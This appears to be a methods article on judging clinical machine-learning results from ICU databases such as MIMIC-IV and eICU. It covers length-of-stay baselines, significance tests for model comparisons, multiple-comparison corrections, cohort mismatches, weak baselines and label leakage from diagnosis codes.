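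Ill, Proios and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in *SLICES*, which benchmarks pretrained networks. They fitted simple linear models on top of the networks to predict how much longer a patient would stay after the first day. When trained on squared error, the linear models had a worse MAE than a constant forecast of the median stay. When refitted with a loss close to absolute error, all of them beat the median by 7–12%. The networks held the same information both times, so a reader who saw only the first result might wrongly conclude that the networks had learned nothing useful about length of stay.

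### The median as a baseline

Predicting the median for everyone requires no model, so its MAE shows how much of a result comes free. A simple way to use it is:

share of error removed = 1 − MAE of the model ÷ MAE of the median

*Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Length of Stay Prediction* (Vandenberghe, Wamba Momo and colleagues) reports two baselines for MIMIC-IV that ignore differences between patients. Predicting the median stay for everyone gave an MAE of 2.18 days, and predicting the mean gave 2.47 days, or 7 hours more. A recurrent neural network (GRU) using measurements from the first 24 hours reached 1.87 days. Adding demographic data lowered the MAE to 1.79 days, and the best version, which added the patient's earlier transfers between wards, reached 1.76.

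The error fell from 1.87 to 1.79 days, a gain of 0.08 day, or 1.9 hours, which was significant at the 1% level. This is a 4% reduction in error and a 26% increase in the lead over the median, which grew from 0.31 to 0.39 day. All three descriptions are correct, but a hospital can see what it would get only from the figure in hours.

| Study and data | What the models predict | MAE of the median, days | MAE of the models, days | Share of error removed |
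|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vandenberghe and colleagues, MIMIC-IV | Total ICU stay, once, at 24 hours | 2.18 | GRU 1.87, best 1.76 | 14%, 19% |
| Rocheteau and colleagues, MIMIC-IV | Remaining ICU stay, every hour | 4.60 | LSTM 3.68, TPC 2.39 | 20%, 48% |
| Rocheteau and colleagues, eICU | Remaining ICU stay, every hour | 2.76 | LSTM 2.39, TPC 1.78 | 13%, 36% |

TPC was tested on a harder task than the GRU, so its higher MAE (2.39 days on MIMIC-IV, against the GRU's 1.87) does not show that it is the worse model. Vandenberghe and colleagues, who tested the GRU, left out stays of a day or less and capped the rest at 14 days, which limits the largest errors. Rocheteau and colleagues, who tested TPC, kept long stays at full length and made a prediction every hour, so a patient who stayed ten days counted more than ten times as often as one who stayed one day.

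Zi and colleagues do not compare S²G-Net with a baseline that predicts the median stay for every patient, but that baseline's error can be estimated from their description of the cohort. Its MAE equals the mean stay minus the average of the shorter half of stays. The mean was 3.5 days, and the published quartiles suggest that the shorter half averaged about 1.1 days, which gives an MAE of roughly 2.4 days. On this estimate, S²G-Net's MAE is about 22% lower than the baseline's, GraphGPS's 20% lower and XGBoost's 18% lower.

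### Long stays and free beds

An average error over all patients can hide large errors for the patients who matter most to a bed manager. Rocheteau and colleagues broke down TPC's percentage error by time since admission and predicted remaining stay. Forecasts of a long stay were unreliable on the first day and improved quickly after that. The early forecasts were too low because the model seemed to predict very long stays only after a day or two of data. The researchers suggest telling staff not to act on a long forecast made on the first day.

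They grouped patients by predicted stay because a clinician using the model knows that figure and learns the true stay only later. Grouping by true stay still helps show whether a gain came from short or long stays. But it makes almost any model look biased, since an imperfect forecast tends to be too low for the stays that turn out longest.

Errors also differ between care units. Wamba Momo and colleagues predicted the time from ICU admission to hospital discharge in MIMIC-IV and found an MAE of 3.3 days in the cardiac vascular unit and 7.2 days in the neurosurgical unit. They report that the cardiac unit's own model had an error 1.79 days lower than a single model for all units. This appears to compare the error on cardiac patients with the error on all patients. Cardiac stays were shorter and varied less, so either model would probably have a lower error on them. A fair test would run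 both models on the same cardiac patients. Their main result was a significant gain of 1–5% in some units when each unit's model started with weights learned in another unit. On errors of four to five days, that is about one to six hours.

For a bed manager, the number of occupied beds matters more than any single patient's forecast. Rocheteau and colleagues simulated occupancy in 500 virtual units of 16 eICU patients each. If the model predicts one discharge too early and another too late, the errors cancel in the bed count, but a consistent bias does not. Beyond the first day, TPC underestimated occupancy by about 0.8 patients, so a unit of 16 would appear to have almost one more free bed than it did.

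Lowering the MAE may not remove such a bias and can make it worse. In the five-patient example, predicting the median gave the better MAE but forecast only 10 of the 20 bed-days. A paper that claims to help with bed planning should therefore report the error in the number of occupied beds as well as the MAE.

### Checking a reported gain

*LLM4EHR* (2026) reports a model that predicts the remaining ICU stay with an MAE of 2.343 days. The next best model, a recurrent network called GRU-D, has an MAE of 2.352 days.

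1. Convert the gain to hours or minutes, taking the square root of any MSE first. The difference of 0.009 day is 13 minutes, and the paper does not mark it as significant. The results section calls the two models "on par", but the highlights on the first page include length of stay among the tasks with consistent gains. A version trained without one part of the new method had an MAE of 2.340 days, which is 4 minutes better than the full model.

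2. Compare the error with that of the median, and check that the models had the same loss function. GRU-D and the new model both used a loss suited to skewed stays, so the comparison is fair in that respect. The paper gives no result for the median, so a reader can't tell how much of the accuracy comes free.

3. Look for the error by length of stay, and find out which predictions the average leaves out. The MAE here excludes the 5% of predictions made when the patient had more than 30 days left. The models also made no predictions in the last 24 hours before discharge, which is when a bed manager most needs to know whether a bed is about to become free.

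4. Name the decision that would change. A hospital might use a forecast to decide whether to go ahead with an operation tomorrow that will need an ICU bed. The useful figure would be how often each model correctly predicts that a bed will be free, compared with the staff's own estimate. When forecasts are wrong by 56 hours on average, making them 13 minutes more accurate is unlikely to change that decision.

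## Testing whether a difference exceeds chance

Suppose a paper reports an AUROC of 0.853 ± 0.010 for its new model and 0.850 ± 0.010 for the baseline. Readers need to know what the ± stands for to judge whether the gain would appear again, but many papers don't explain it. It can describe variation between training runs, between splits of the data or between samples of patients, and each kind of variation needs a different test.

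### What "±" can mean

Training a neural network involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order in which the network sees the patients. A number called the seed fixes these choices, so a new seed gives a slightly different model from the same data. Researchers can also vary the data. They may repeatedly split the patients at random into training and test sets. In cross-validation, they divide the data into parts, called folds, and test a model on each fold after training it on the others. They can also keep one trained model and resample its test patients with the bootstrap.

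| What changes between scores | What the spread reflects | What it tells us about new patients |
|---|---|---|
| Training seed | Luck in training | Nothing, because the test patients stay the same |
| Random division of the data | Luck in which patients are in each set, and usually the seed too | Something, but the divisions share most of their patients |
| Cross-validation fold | The same | Something, but the training sets overlap |
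| Bootstrap resample of test patients | Luck in which patients are in the test set | How the score of this trained model would vary with other patients of the same kind |

None of the four covers patients at another hospital.

How to calculate a standard error from the spread of scores also depends on how the scores were produced. With ten seeds, the standard error of the mean score is the standard deviation divided by √10. With ten random divisions of the data, this formula gives too small a value because the divisions overlap. With the bootstrap, the standard deviation of the resampled scores is already the standard error. Dividing it by the square root of the number of resamples is a mistake, because the result would shrink toward zero as more resamples were drawn, even with no new data.

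Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, compared these sources of variation on five deep-learning tasks. The choice of data mattered most, so a paper that varies only the seed leaves out the largest source. The starting weights and the search for good model settings each usually produced less than half as much variance, though still enough to affect conclusions. Repeating everything for each run takes a great deal of computation, so they recommend varying as many sources at once as computing resources allow, including the division of the data.

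### Separate intervals for seeds and patients

Li, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *ICare-DT*, reported uncertainty due to the training seed separately from uncertainty due to the sample of patients. ICare-DT is a neural network that updates its forecasts for an ICU patient every hour. Li's team trained it on eICU with five seeds. For death in the unit within the next 48 hours, the average AUROC was 0.798, with a 95% interval across seeds of 0.768 to 0.828. The paper states that such intervals describe only variation between seeds. The team calculated the patient intervals by resampling whole patients, each with all their stays.

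The 48-hour forecast covered 11,498 stays, 294 of which ended in death within that time. A standard formula, explained below, gives an interval of about 0.767 to 0.829 for the uncertainty from patient sampling. This is almost the same as the seed interval, but the two reflect different sources of uncertainty, so the total uncertainty is larger than either interval alone.

With other models, the random seed makes little difference. On MIMIC-IV, Li and colleagues tested a gradient boosting model, the same kind of method as XGBoost, with and without ICare-DT's summary of each patient.

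| Outcome to predict | Gain in AUROC | 95% interval over patients | Range of the baseline's AUROC over five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute kidney injury | 0.0035 | 0.0007 to 0.0065 | 0.0004 |
| Low blood pressure | 0.0010 | −0.0012 to 0.0033 | 0.0008 |

Both gains would look real if judged only against the baseline's seeds, since each is larger than the whole range in the last column. The patient intervals support only the gain for kidney injury. That gain probably isn't due to the choice of test patients, but it is very small, and the researchers did not assess whether it matters clinically.

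### Overlapping spreads

Mottalib, Phan and Beheshti (2025) present HyMaTE, a network that combines two designs for long sequences, Mamba and the transformer. They report means and standard deviations over "10 repeated experiments" but do not say whether the random seed, the data split or both changed, and they give no significance test. Most of HyMaTE's ranges (mean ± standard deviation) overlap those of the best competing model.

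If only the seed changed, a reader can run a rough test from the published figures:

t = gain ÷ √((SD₁² + SD₂²) ÷ 10)

With ten runs per model, a t above about 2.1 or 2.2 is significant at the 5% level.

| MIMIC-IV task | Score | HyMaTE | Best rival | Gain | t | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | AUROC | 0.907 ± 0.025 | 0.881 ± 0.021 | 0.026 | 2.5 | 0.02 |
| Death in hospital | AUPRC | 0.648 ± 0.021 | 0.637 ± 0.095 | 0.011 | 0.4 | 0.73 |
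| Stay over a week | AUROC | 0.802 ± 0.055 | 0.781 ± 0.027 | 0.021 | 1.1 | 0.30 |
| Stay over a week | AUPRC | 0.495 ± 0.011 | 0.435 ± 0.038 | 0.060 | 4.8 | below 0.001 |
| Readmission within a month | AUROC | 0.798 ± 0.035 | 0.772 ± 0.024 | 0.026 | 1.9 | 0.07 |
| Readmission within a month | AUPRC | 0.624 ± 0.032 | 0.592 ± 0.024 | 0.032 | 2.5 | 0.02 |

Overlapping ranges don't rule out a significant difference. In the first row, the ranges 0.882 to 0.932 and 0.860 to 0.902 overlap, but the difference between the means would be significant if the runs were independent. This is because the standard deviation describes the spread of single runs, and an average of ten runs is about three times as precise as one run.

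HyMaTE also came first on all ten scores in the paper, including those from two other datasets. This is evidence against pure luck, but weaker evidence than ten independent wins would be, because the three MIMIC-IV tasks share patients and each pair of scores comes from the same predictions. The paper's results also appear to contain a copying error, because for two of the weaker competing models, the results for deaths in MIMIC-IV match those for weight loss in children at other hospitals to the last digit. This does not affect the competing models in the table above.

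If the data were split differently between runs, the published spreads can't show whether a difference between models exceeds chance. The invented example below uses five splits, and models B and C would have identical entries in a results table.

| Division | A | B | B − A | C | C − A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.824 | 0.826 | +0.002 | 0.878 | +0.054 |
| 2 | 0.839 | 0.841 | +0.002 | 0.826 | −0.013 |
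| 3 | 0.850 | 0.852 | +0.002 | 0.863 | +0.013 |
| 4 | 0.861 | 0.863 | +0.002 | 0.841 | −0.020 |
| 5 | 0.876 | 0.878 | +0.002 | 0.852 | −0.024 |
| Mean ± SD | 0.850 ± 0.020 | 0.852 ± 0.020 | 0.002 ± 0.000 | 0.852 ± 0.020 | 0.002 ± 0.032 |

Model B beats model A in all five divisions of the data. Scores vary by 0.02 across the divisions because some test sets contain harder patients, but those patients are equally hard for both models. Model C beats A in only two divisions, and its average lead comes from the first. The evidence for an improvement is the difference between the two models' scores within each division, so a paper should report the mean and spread of those differences.

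Even when two models' scores don't overlap across seeds, the difference may be due to chance. If each model's score varies by only 0.0005 between seeds, a gap of 0.002 will look clear, but it could still disappear with other patients.

Pairing helps only if the paired scores share something that affects both, such as the same test patients. Scores paired by seed usually don't, because the same seed gives two different networks unrelated starting weights. *LLM4EHR* used paired t-tests over ten seeds for its model of ICU records. For predicting death, its AUPRC was 0.008 above the next best model's on both MIMIC-IV and another dataset, PhysioNet 2012. The two models' scores had spreads of 0.008 and 0.009 on both datasets, but only the PhysioNet gain was significant. That difference in significance may come only from which runs were paired with each other.

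### The uncertainty of one AUROC

Hanley and McNeil published a formula in 1982 that estimates the standard error of an AUROC from the score and the numbers of patients with and without the outcome. A reader can therefore use it when a paper reports no uncertainty. For an AUROC of A, with n₁ patients who died and n₀ who survived:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] ÷ (n₁ × n₀)

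Q₁ = A ÷ (2 − A)

Q₂ = 2A² ÷ (1 + A)

Q₁ estimates the chance that two random patients who died both rank above a random survivor. Q₂ estimates the chance that one random patient who died ranks above two random survivors. Both approximations assume a particular shape for the distribution of predicted risks.

The mortality test set of the Harutyunyan benchmark has 3,236 stays. Harutyunyan and colleagues report 2,797 deaths in 21,139 stays (13.23%) in the training and test sets combined. At that rate, the test set would contain 428 deaths. For an AUROC of 0.86, Q₁ is 0.754, Q₂ is 0.795 and the standard error is 0.012, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.84 to 0.88. The standard error would still round to 0.012 if the test set had 370 deaths.

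About 96% of the variance comes from the last term in the brackets, which depends almost entirely on the number of deaths. Doubling the number of survivors would hardly narrow the interval. A paper with a test set of several thousand patients should therefore report how many of them had the outcome.

An interval of 0.84 to 0.88 doesn't mean that two models on this test set must differ by 0.04. They face the same patients, so their scores tend to rise and fall together from one sample to another. If r is the correlation between the two AUROCs over such samples, and both have the same standard error, the standard error of the difference is:

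SE of the difference = SE × √(2 × (1 − r))

| Correlation r | SE of the difference | Smallest gain with a 95% interval above zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (separate groups of patients) | 0.016 | 0.032 |
| 0.80 | 0.007 | 0.014 |
| 0.90 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 0.95 | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| 0.99 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

A gain from 0.850 to 0.853 would be detectable here only if the models were nearly interchangeable, with a correlation of about 0.99. At a correlation of 0.95, the test set would need nearly 2,500 deaths, almost as many as the whole benchmark contains. Computing the correlation takes seconds but requires both models' predictions, which a results table doesn't include.

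### Testing two models on the same patients

**The paired bootstrap** works for any score, including AUPRC, kappa, Jaccard similarity and errors in days.

1. Draw a bootstrap sample of the test patients, keeping all of each patient's stays together.
2. Score both models on this sample and subtract one score from the other.
3. Repeat at least 2,000 times, and take the middle 95% of the differences as the interval.

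Harutyunyan's team resampled the mortality test set 10,000 times and called one model significantly better than another if it scored higher in more than 95% of the resamples. This one-sided rule is easier to meet than a 95% interval that excludes zero. Even so, most of the differences between models for mortality were not significant, which the researchers attribute to the small test set. Only three of six recurrent networks (LSTMs) were significantly better than logistic regression.

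**DeLong's test**, published by DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson in 1988, compares two AUROCs without resampling. Each patient who died gets a value equal to the share of survivors ranked below them, and each survivor gets the share of deaths ranked above them. In the earlier example, the patients who died had predicted risks of 0.9 and 0.4, and the survivors had 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The patients who died get values of 1 and 0.75, and the survivors get 0.5, 1, 1 and 1. The values in each group average 0.875, which is the AUROC.

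The spread of these values gives the standard error:

SE² = variance among those who died ÷ n₁ + variance among survivors ÷ n₀

With six patients, this comes to 0.18, so the AUROC of 0.875 is a very imprecise estimate. To compare two models, DeLong's method subtracts one model's value from the other's for each patient and applies the same formula to the differences. Dividing the gain by its standard error gives a z-score, and the gain is significant at the 5% level if the z-score exceeds about 1.96. The result is usually close to that of a paired bootstrap.

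For MAE, the calculation is simpler. The standard error of the gain is the standard deviation of the per-patient differences in error, divided by the square root of the number of patients. S²G-Net's MAE for length of stay was 72 minutes lower than its best rival's on 9,803 test stays. That gain would exceed chance variation between patients if the per-stay differences had a standard deviation below 2.5 days, which is plausible for two models with average errors under two days. However, the gain was not significant over the paper's five training runs, so a team needs to check variation between training runs as well as between patients.

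Both DeLong's test and the simple MAE formula assume that cases are independent. Repeated stays by the same patient violate this assumption only slightly. In ICare-DT's main comparison, where patients averaged 1.02 to 1.12 stays each, resampling patients instead of stays typically widened the intervals by 0.4%.

Hourly predictions are a much bigger problem. The Harutyunyan test set for length of stay has 525,912 hourly points from about 6,300 stays, or roughly 83 per stay. The best MAE, 94.0 hours, has a published interval of 93.6 to 94.4. An interval that narrow would make sense if the resampling treated every hour as a separate case. But a forecast that is four days too long at noon will probably be about as wrong at one o'clock. In the extreme case where all errors within a stay are the same, the true interval would be about nine times as wide. Resampling whole patients solves the problem.

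These tests also treat the trained models as fixed. They show whether one trained network outperforms another on similar patients. A team also has to repeat the training to find out whether the method would outperform the other again.

### Testing over repeated divisions of the data

When researchers divide the data many times, the ordinary paired t-test treats each division as a new experiment. The divisions reuse the same patients, so the test exaggerates the evidence. Nadeau and Bengio proposed a correction in 2003. If s is the standard deviation of the differences and J is the number of divisions:

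ordinary t = mean difference ÷ (s × √(1/J))

corrected t = mean difference ÷ (s × √(1/J + test share ÷ training share))

MiranDa's 16-minute gain came from 30 random divisions, with 70% of the stays for training and 15% for testing. The correction raises the variance factor from 1/30 = 0.033 to 1/30 + 15/70 = 0.248. This is 7.4 times as large, so t shrinks by a factor of √7.4, or about 2.7. With 30 divisions, the corrected t must exceed 2.05 to be significant at the 5% level, so an ordinary t-test would have to give a t of about 5.6, or a p-value of about 0.000005. An ordinary p-value of 0.001 becomes about 0.19 after the correction.

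For MiranDa's gain of 0.011 day to pass, the standard deviation of the gain between divisions would have to be below 0.011 day, or about 16 minutes. Each model's average had a standard deviation of more than 0.15 day, or 3.6 hours, so the two averages would need a correlation of at least 0.997. That is possible, since the two models recommend similar drugs and use the same search, but the published spreads aren't enough to confirm it. Passing would show that the gain in the score was stable, but it would still be doubtful whether the score measures shorter stays.

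Increasing the number of divisions from 30 to 3,000 would reduce the corrected standard error by only 7%, because the term 15/70 does not depend on the number of divisions. Reducing the uncertainty much further would require more patients.

The correction also matters for HyMaTE, whose MIMIC-IV data were split 60:20:20 into training, validation and test sets. If each of the ten experiments used a new random split, the variance factor would rise from 0.1 to 0.43. The t-statistic for the difference in AUROC for predicting death would then fall from 2.5 to 1.2, which is far from significant unless the two models' scores rose and fell together across splits. Because the paper does not explain what its ± values represent, both conclusions remain possible.

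Nadeau and Bengio's correction is approximate because nobody can estimate the effect of overlap exactly from a single dataset. It uses a simple guess based on the sizes of the training and test sets, which is still much safer than assuming no overlap.

### Many comparisons

With a 5% threshold, an average of one test in 20 gives a false alarm when there are no true differences. Papers often compare models on several tasks and scores, so some significant results are likely to be due to luck. The main tables in *LLM4EHR* contain 18 tests, of which 13 were significant in favour of the new model. If there were no true differences and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 60%, but random variation between seeds can't plausibly explain 13. The overall advantage on this division of the data is therefore convincing, even if a few of the 13 are false alarms.

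Holm's method keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% for a whole group of tests. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. For the six HyMaTE comparisons above, the first threshold is 0.05/6 = 0.008, and the p-value for AUPRC on long stays is below it. The second is 0.05/5 = 0.01, and the p-values of 0.02 are above it. Only one of the three apparently significant gains remains significant, even on the favourable assumption about seeds.

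Li's team chose two main outcomes in advance for this comparison of ICare-DT on MIMIC-IV, and named them in their protocol: kidney injury and low blood pressure. They used Holm's method to correct for testing both. The correction doubled the p-value for kidney injury from 0.009 to 0.018, which was still statistically significant. Choosing the outcomes beforehand matters as much as the correction, because the correction can't account for tests that a team ran but didn't report.

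LLM4EHR's tests compare only the best model with the second best in each column. This is reasonable for a claim to outperform every other model, because the runner-up is usually the hardest to beat. However, a lower-ranked model can have more variable results, so a significant gain over the runner-up does not guarantee one over the rest. The runner-up also changes from column to column. For deaths in MIMIC-IV it is a model trained on clinical notes, for decompensation it is a plain transformer, and for the MAE of length of stay it is the recurrent network GRU-D. The asterisks therefore don't show how the new model compares with any one alternative across all the tasks, which a hospital already using that alternative would want to know.

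Choosing the best version of a new model on the test set creates a hidden multiple comparison. Suppose a team tries five versions, none of them truly better than the baseline, and the standard error of each difference is 0.005. If the errors are independent, the best version will appear to beat the baseline by about 0.006 on average. A significance test applied to this version alone, with no correction for the selection, will overstate the evidence for an improvement. The team should choose the version on validation data and use the test set once.

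Even that doesn't protect a public benchmark on which many teams have already tested their ideas. Li's team disclosed 34 earlier uses of their MIMIC-IV test data, including tests of earlier versions of their model, and they knew those results when they planned the final analysis. Few papers disclose enough to judge this risk.

### How common unsupported claims are

The best evidence on how often papers claim more than their test sets can support comes from medical imaging. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 347 papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading conference in that field, 126 on image classification and 221 on segmentation (outlining organs or tumours). More than 80% put the best result in bold to support a claim of superiority, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers ran a significance test. Many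 reported standard deviations, but no classification paper gave one for an independent test set. Theirs came from cross-validation folds, different training set-ups or unclear methods.

Christodoulou and colleagues then estimated the probability of a false claim, which is the probability that the second-ranked model is really at least as good as the first. For classification, they calculated it from the size of the test set, both models' accuracies and the share of images that both models classify correctly. For example, a test set might have 500 images, with one model 75% accurate, the other 74% accurate, and both right on 67% of the images.

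| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First model right | 335 | 40 |
| First model wrong | 35 | 90 |

Only the 75 images that one model gets right and the other gets wrong can show which model is better. A split of 40 to 35 is close to what coin tosses would give, and the probability that the second model is at least as good is about 28%. With 4,000 images and the same percentages, the split would be 320 to 280 and the probability about 5%. This agrees with the paper's simulations. The typical test set had 500 images, and the typical gain in accuracy was 0.01. Supporting a gain that small would take a test set at least eight times as large.

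The probability of a false claim was above 5% in 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the segmentation papers. It was above 30% in 58% of the classification papers and 25% of the segmentation papers. The 86% includes papers with a 6% probability as well as papers with 45%, so it doesn't mean that 86% of the claims are false. It is also based on only 43 papers, the ones that reported accuracy, a separate test set and its size.

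The weakest input is the agreement between models, which the papers didn't report. The researchers took a typical value of 67% from five networks on 12 other imaging tasks and adjusted it where it was impossible for a given paper. Two models in the same paper may well agree more than that, which would make small gains more credible, but the main conclusion held when the researchers used 83%. The method accounts only for chance in the choice of test images, not for training seeds or repeated use of the test set, so the real risk could be higher.

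The 86% doesn't apply to MIMIC papers, because their test sets are usually larger and their main score is usually AUROC or an error in days rather than accuracy. On the 3,236 stays of the Harutyunyan mortality test, a gain of 0.01 in accuracy means 32 more correct predictions. By the same reasoning, the probability of a false claim would fall below 5% if there were fewer than about 390 stays (12%) on which only one of the two models was right. Two good models could easily meet that condition. For a gain of 0.003, the limit falls to about 35 stays (1%), which is much harder to meet. Larger test sets therefore make it fairly safe to claim a gain of a percentage point, but not a gain of a few thousandths.

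The same team's free online tool, *Claims Reloaded*, from the German Cancer Research Center (DKFZ), makes this kind of estimate. A reviewer can enter the experiment's details from the paper and download a report. Researchers can instead upload a file with the result for each case, so they don't have to assume how much the models agree. The tool covers only classification and segmentation, so it can't be used for errors measured in days. The underlying paper's formula for classification uses accuracy, not AUROC.

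Researchers who work with MIMIC should be careful with the upload option. Li's team understood the databases' agreements to forbid sharing data derived from individual patients, which could include a file of per-patient results. Christodoulou's team has published its code, so researchers can run the calculation on their own machines instead.

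## Checking cohorts, baselines and data leakage

A statistical test can show that one model outscored another by more than chance would allow, but not why. Differences in the patients included, unequal tuning or the use of information from after the moment of prediction can produce a gain that recurs in every rerun but has nothing to do with the new method. On MIMIC, each of these problems can change a score by more than most new methods do.

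### Cohorts that don't match

Researchers who predict death from MIMIC usually write their own database query to select the patients and hours of data and to define death, then describe it in a paragraph or two of the paper. Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2017), in *Reproducibility in critical care*, tested whether such descriptions are enough to rebuild the same group of patients, or cohort. They wrote new queries for 38 experiments from 28 published studies, using the text alone. In half of the experiments, the size of their cohort differed from the published one by 25% or more. The largest gap was between 10,202 patients in the paper and 21,969 in the new query. Only three of the 28 papers came with code.

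Some of the gaps probably come from rules that the researchers applied but didn't write down. Several studies of death within a year of leaving hospital seem to have excluded patients who died before discharge, a step the researchers may have thought too obvious to mention. In one of these studies, 12% of the patients died, compared with 25% in the rebuilt cohort.

Johnson and colleagues also trained two simple models, logistic regression and gradient boosting, on each rebuilt cohort, using a short list of vital signs and laboratory results and no tuning. For death in hospital, logistic regression matched or beat the published model in 14 of 22 experiments (64%), and gradient boosting did so in 18 (82%). The team warns that differences between the cohorts confound the comparison, so these results do not show that most of the published models were useless.

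The Harutyunyan benchmark's published AUROC for mortality was 0.863, and gradient boosting reached 0.941 on the rebuilt cohort. But the rebuilt cohort has 45,493 stays, while the benchmark's mortality task has 21,139 because that task excludes stays shorter than 48 hours. The rebuilt cohort appears to include them. If a patient dies after 20 hours, the last blood pressure in a 48-hour window was taken shortly before death, which makes the death much easier to predict.

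Four experiments allow a closer comparison because they all used the same ready-made set of 4,000 patients from a 2012 competition. Their published AUROCs ranged from 0.818 to 0.860. Gradient boosting reached 0.846, ahead of three of the four, while logistic regression reached 0.827, ahead of one. Four experiments are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that an untuned gradient boosting model was hard to beat and that logistic regression's success was partly due to mismatched cohorts.

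### Nineteen studies on one benchmark

A fixed benchmark removes the differences between cohorts. Bellamy and colleagues took the 19 studies that had kept the Harutyunyan set-up unchanged and plotted each study's best score against its date. None of the four tasks had a significant trend over about three years. Their search ended in September 2020, so the result does not cover later work. Only three of the studies covered length of stay, which is too few to detect anything but a large improvement. A flat trend could also mean that the models were already close to the best possible score, which is unknown for a task like predicting death.

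They also averaged the scores that different papers had reported for the same types of model. The ± values are standard errors.

| Task | Score | Logistic regression | LSTM | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality | AUROC | 0.834 ± 0.013 | 0.850 ± 0.007 | No |
| Length of stay | Kappa | 0.385 ± 0.017 | 0.439 ± 0.007 | No |
| Phenotyping | Average AUROC | 0.738 ± 0.002 | 0.770 ± 0.0005 | Yes |
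| Decompensation | AUROC | 0.870 ± 0.001 | 0.898 ± 0.003 | Yes |

The neural network had a clear advantage on two tasks. On mortality, the average for logistic regression had a standard error of 0.013, which means that individual papers differed by even more than that, although they ran the same type of model on the same benchmark. Much of the variation probably comes from how each team prepared the inputs and tuned the baseline. A new model can therefore beat logistic regression by 0.01 or 0.02 simply because its developers ran a weak version of the baseline, perhaps without realising it.

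### Recent comparisons with simple baselines

*PyHealth 2.0* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a free toolkit that loads MIMIC and other datasets, defines the tasks and trains more than 25 models through the same code. For the benchmark, the team trained every model for 20 passes over the data with the toolkit's default settings and deliberately did no tuning.

| Task | Plain recurrent network | Transformer | Best model |
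|---|---|---|---|
| Death, MIMIC-III (AUROC) | 0.578 | 0.542 | Recurrent network, 0.578 |
| Death, MIMIC-IV (AUROC) | 0.748 | 0.711 | Deepr, 0.755 |
| Length of stay, MIMIC-IV (accuracy) | 0.457 | 0.420 | Recurrent network, 0.457 |
| Drug recommendation, MIMIC-IV (Jaccard) | 0.430 | 0.466 | EHRMamba, 0.492 |

The plain recurrent network, the oldest and simplest design here, came first on two of the four tasks. EHRMamba, a recent network built for medical records, came first on drug recommendation but last of eight models at predicting deaths in MIMIC-IV, with an AUROC of 0.622.

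These scores are useful as a minimum for other papers' baselines. If a paper's recurrent network scores below the untuned one here on the same task, its baseline is too weak. The scores don't prove that the old design is better, because the networks were trained with identical settings, and a learning rate that suits one network can leave another undertrained.

*Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (November 2026) provides a stronger test of tuned baselines. It compares XGBoost with tEHR, a seven-billion-parameter language model trained on patient records converted to text. The researchers tuned XGBoost's settings and gave both models the same events from each patient's history.

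| AUROC on MIMIC-IV | XGBoost | tEHR | tEHR without numerical values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in the ICU | 0.817 | 0.887 | 0.851 |
| ICU readmission | 0.713 | 0.794 | 0.759 |
| Death in hospital | 0.868 | 0.932 | 0.913 |
| Hospital readmission | 0.742 | 0.775 | 0.752 |

The gains are large for this field, but the inputs were unequal. XGBoost received only a count of how often each code appeared in the record, so its input showed that a patient had had a lactate test but not that the result was alarming. When the researchers also removed the numerical values from tEHR's text, its lead fell from 0.070 to 0.034 for deaths in the ICU, and from 0.033 to 0.010 for hospital readmission.

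tEHR still led on all four tasks, and the scores varied by only about 0.001 between seeds, so the language model probably does add something. How much it adds is uncertain, because XGBoost did not receive the laboratory values, and gradient boosting usually makes good use of numbers. The same paper includes a fairer comparison, a code-based transformer that also receives the measurements, grouped into ranges. It scored 0.866 for deaths in the ICU, 0.021 below tEHR.

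Unequal tuning can affect a comparison in a similar way to unequal inputs. Zi and colleagues describe a search over 75 combinations of settings for S²G-Net, their length-of-stay model, but don't describe one for the models it was compared with. Across the successful trials, R² on the validation patients averaged 0.412, and the best trial reached 0.434. That gain of 0.022 is most of S²G-Net's lead of 0.03 over GraphGPS. If GraphGPS had no similar search, tuning alone could explain much of the difference.

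### Diagnosis codes assigned after discharge

Data leakage occurs when a model uses information, in training or prediction, that would not be available when the prediction is needed. The most common source in MIMIC is probably the diagnosis billing codes. Hospital coders assign them after discharge, based on signed notes from the whole stay, and the database doesn't record when each diagnosis was made.

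Suppose a patient arrives with unexplained abdominal pain, turns out to have appendicitis, goes into septic shock and dies of a cardiac arrest. On the first day, a doctor would know only about the pain. MIMIC stores the codes for the shock and the cardiac arrest under that same admission. A model that uses these codes to predict the death therefore already has information about the cardiac arrest that caused it.

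Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI prediction models and Label Leakage*, measured how much a model can learn this way. They trained three standard models on MIMIC-IV using only age, sex and the codes from the current admission. In predicting death in hospital, logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.98, and random forest and XGBoost each reached 0.97. The most informative codes included brain death, cardiac arrest, palliative care and "do not resuscitate" status. A code for uncomplicated haemorrhoids also helped. The researchers suggest that it is a sign of survival because doctors record minor complaints when a patient is fairly stable.

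One way to avoid this leak is to predict a later event. In an example PyHealth task from Wu and colleagues, the model uses the codes from one hospital visit to predict death at the next. Their best AUROC for death in MIMIC-IV was 0.755. Predicting death at the next visit is harder and involves different patients, so leakage doesn't explain the whole gap between 0.755 and 0.98. But anyone who sees an AUROC of 0.98 for death in hospital should first check whether the inputs include diagnosis codes.

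Ramadan and colleagues then reviewed 100 prediction studies on MIMIC, chosen by citations per year, so the sample may not be typical. Of the 92 that predicted something within the same admission, 37 (40.2%) used that admission's codes as inputs. These 37 have a possible leak, but the count doesn't distinguish papers that depend heavily on the codes from papers that would lose little without them. Doctors usually know about a patient's diabetes at admission, for instance, so a model that used only codes for chronic conditions might perform almost as well in practice.

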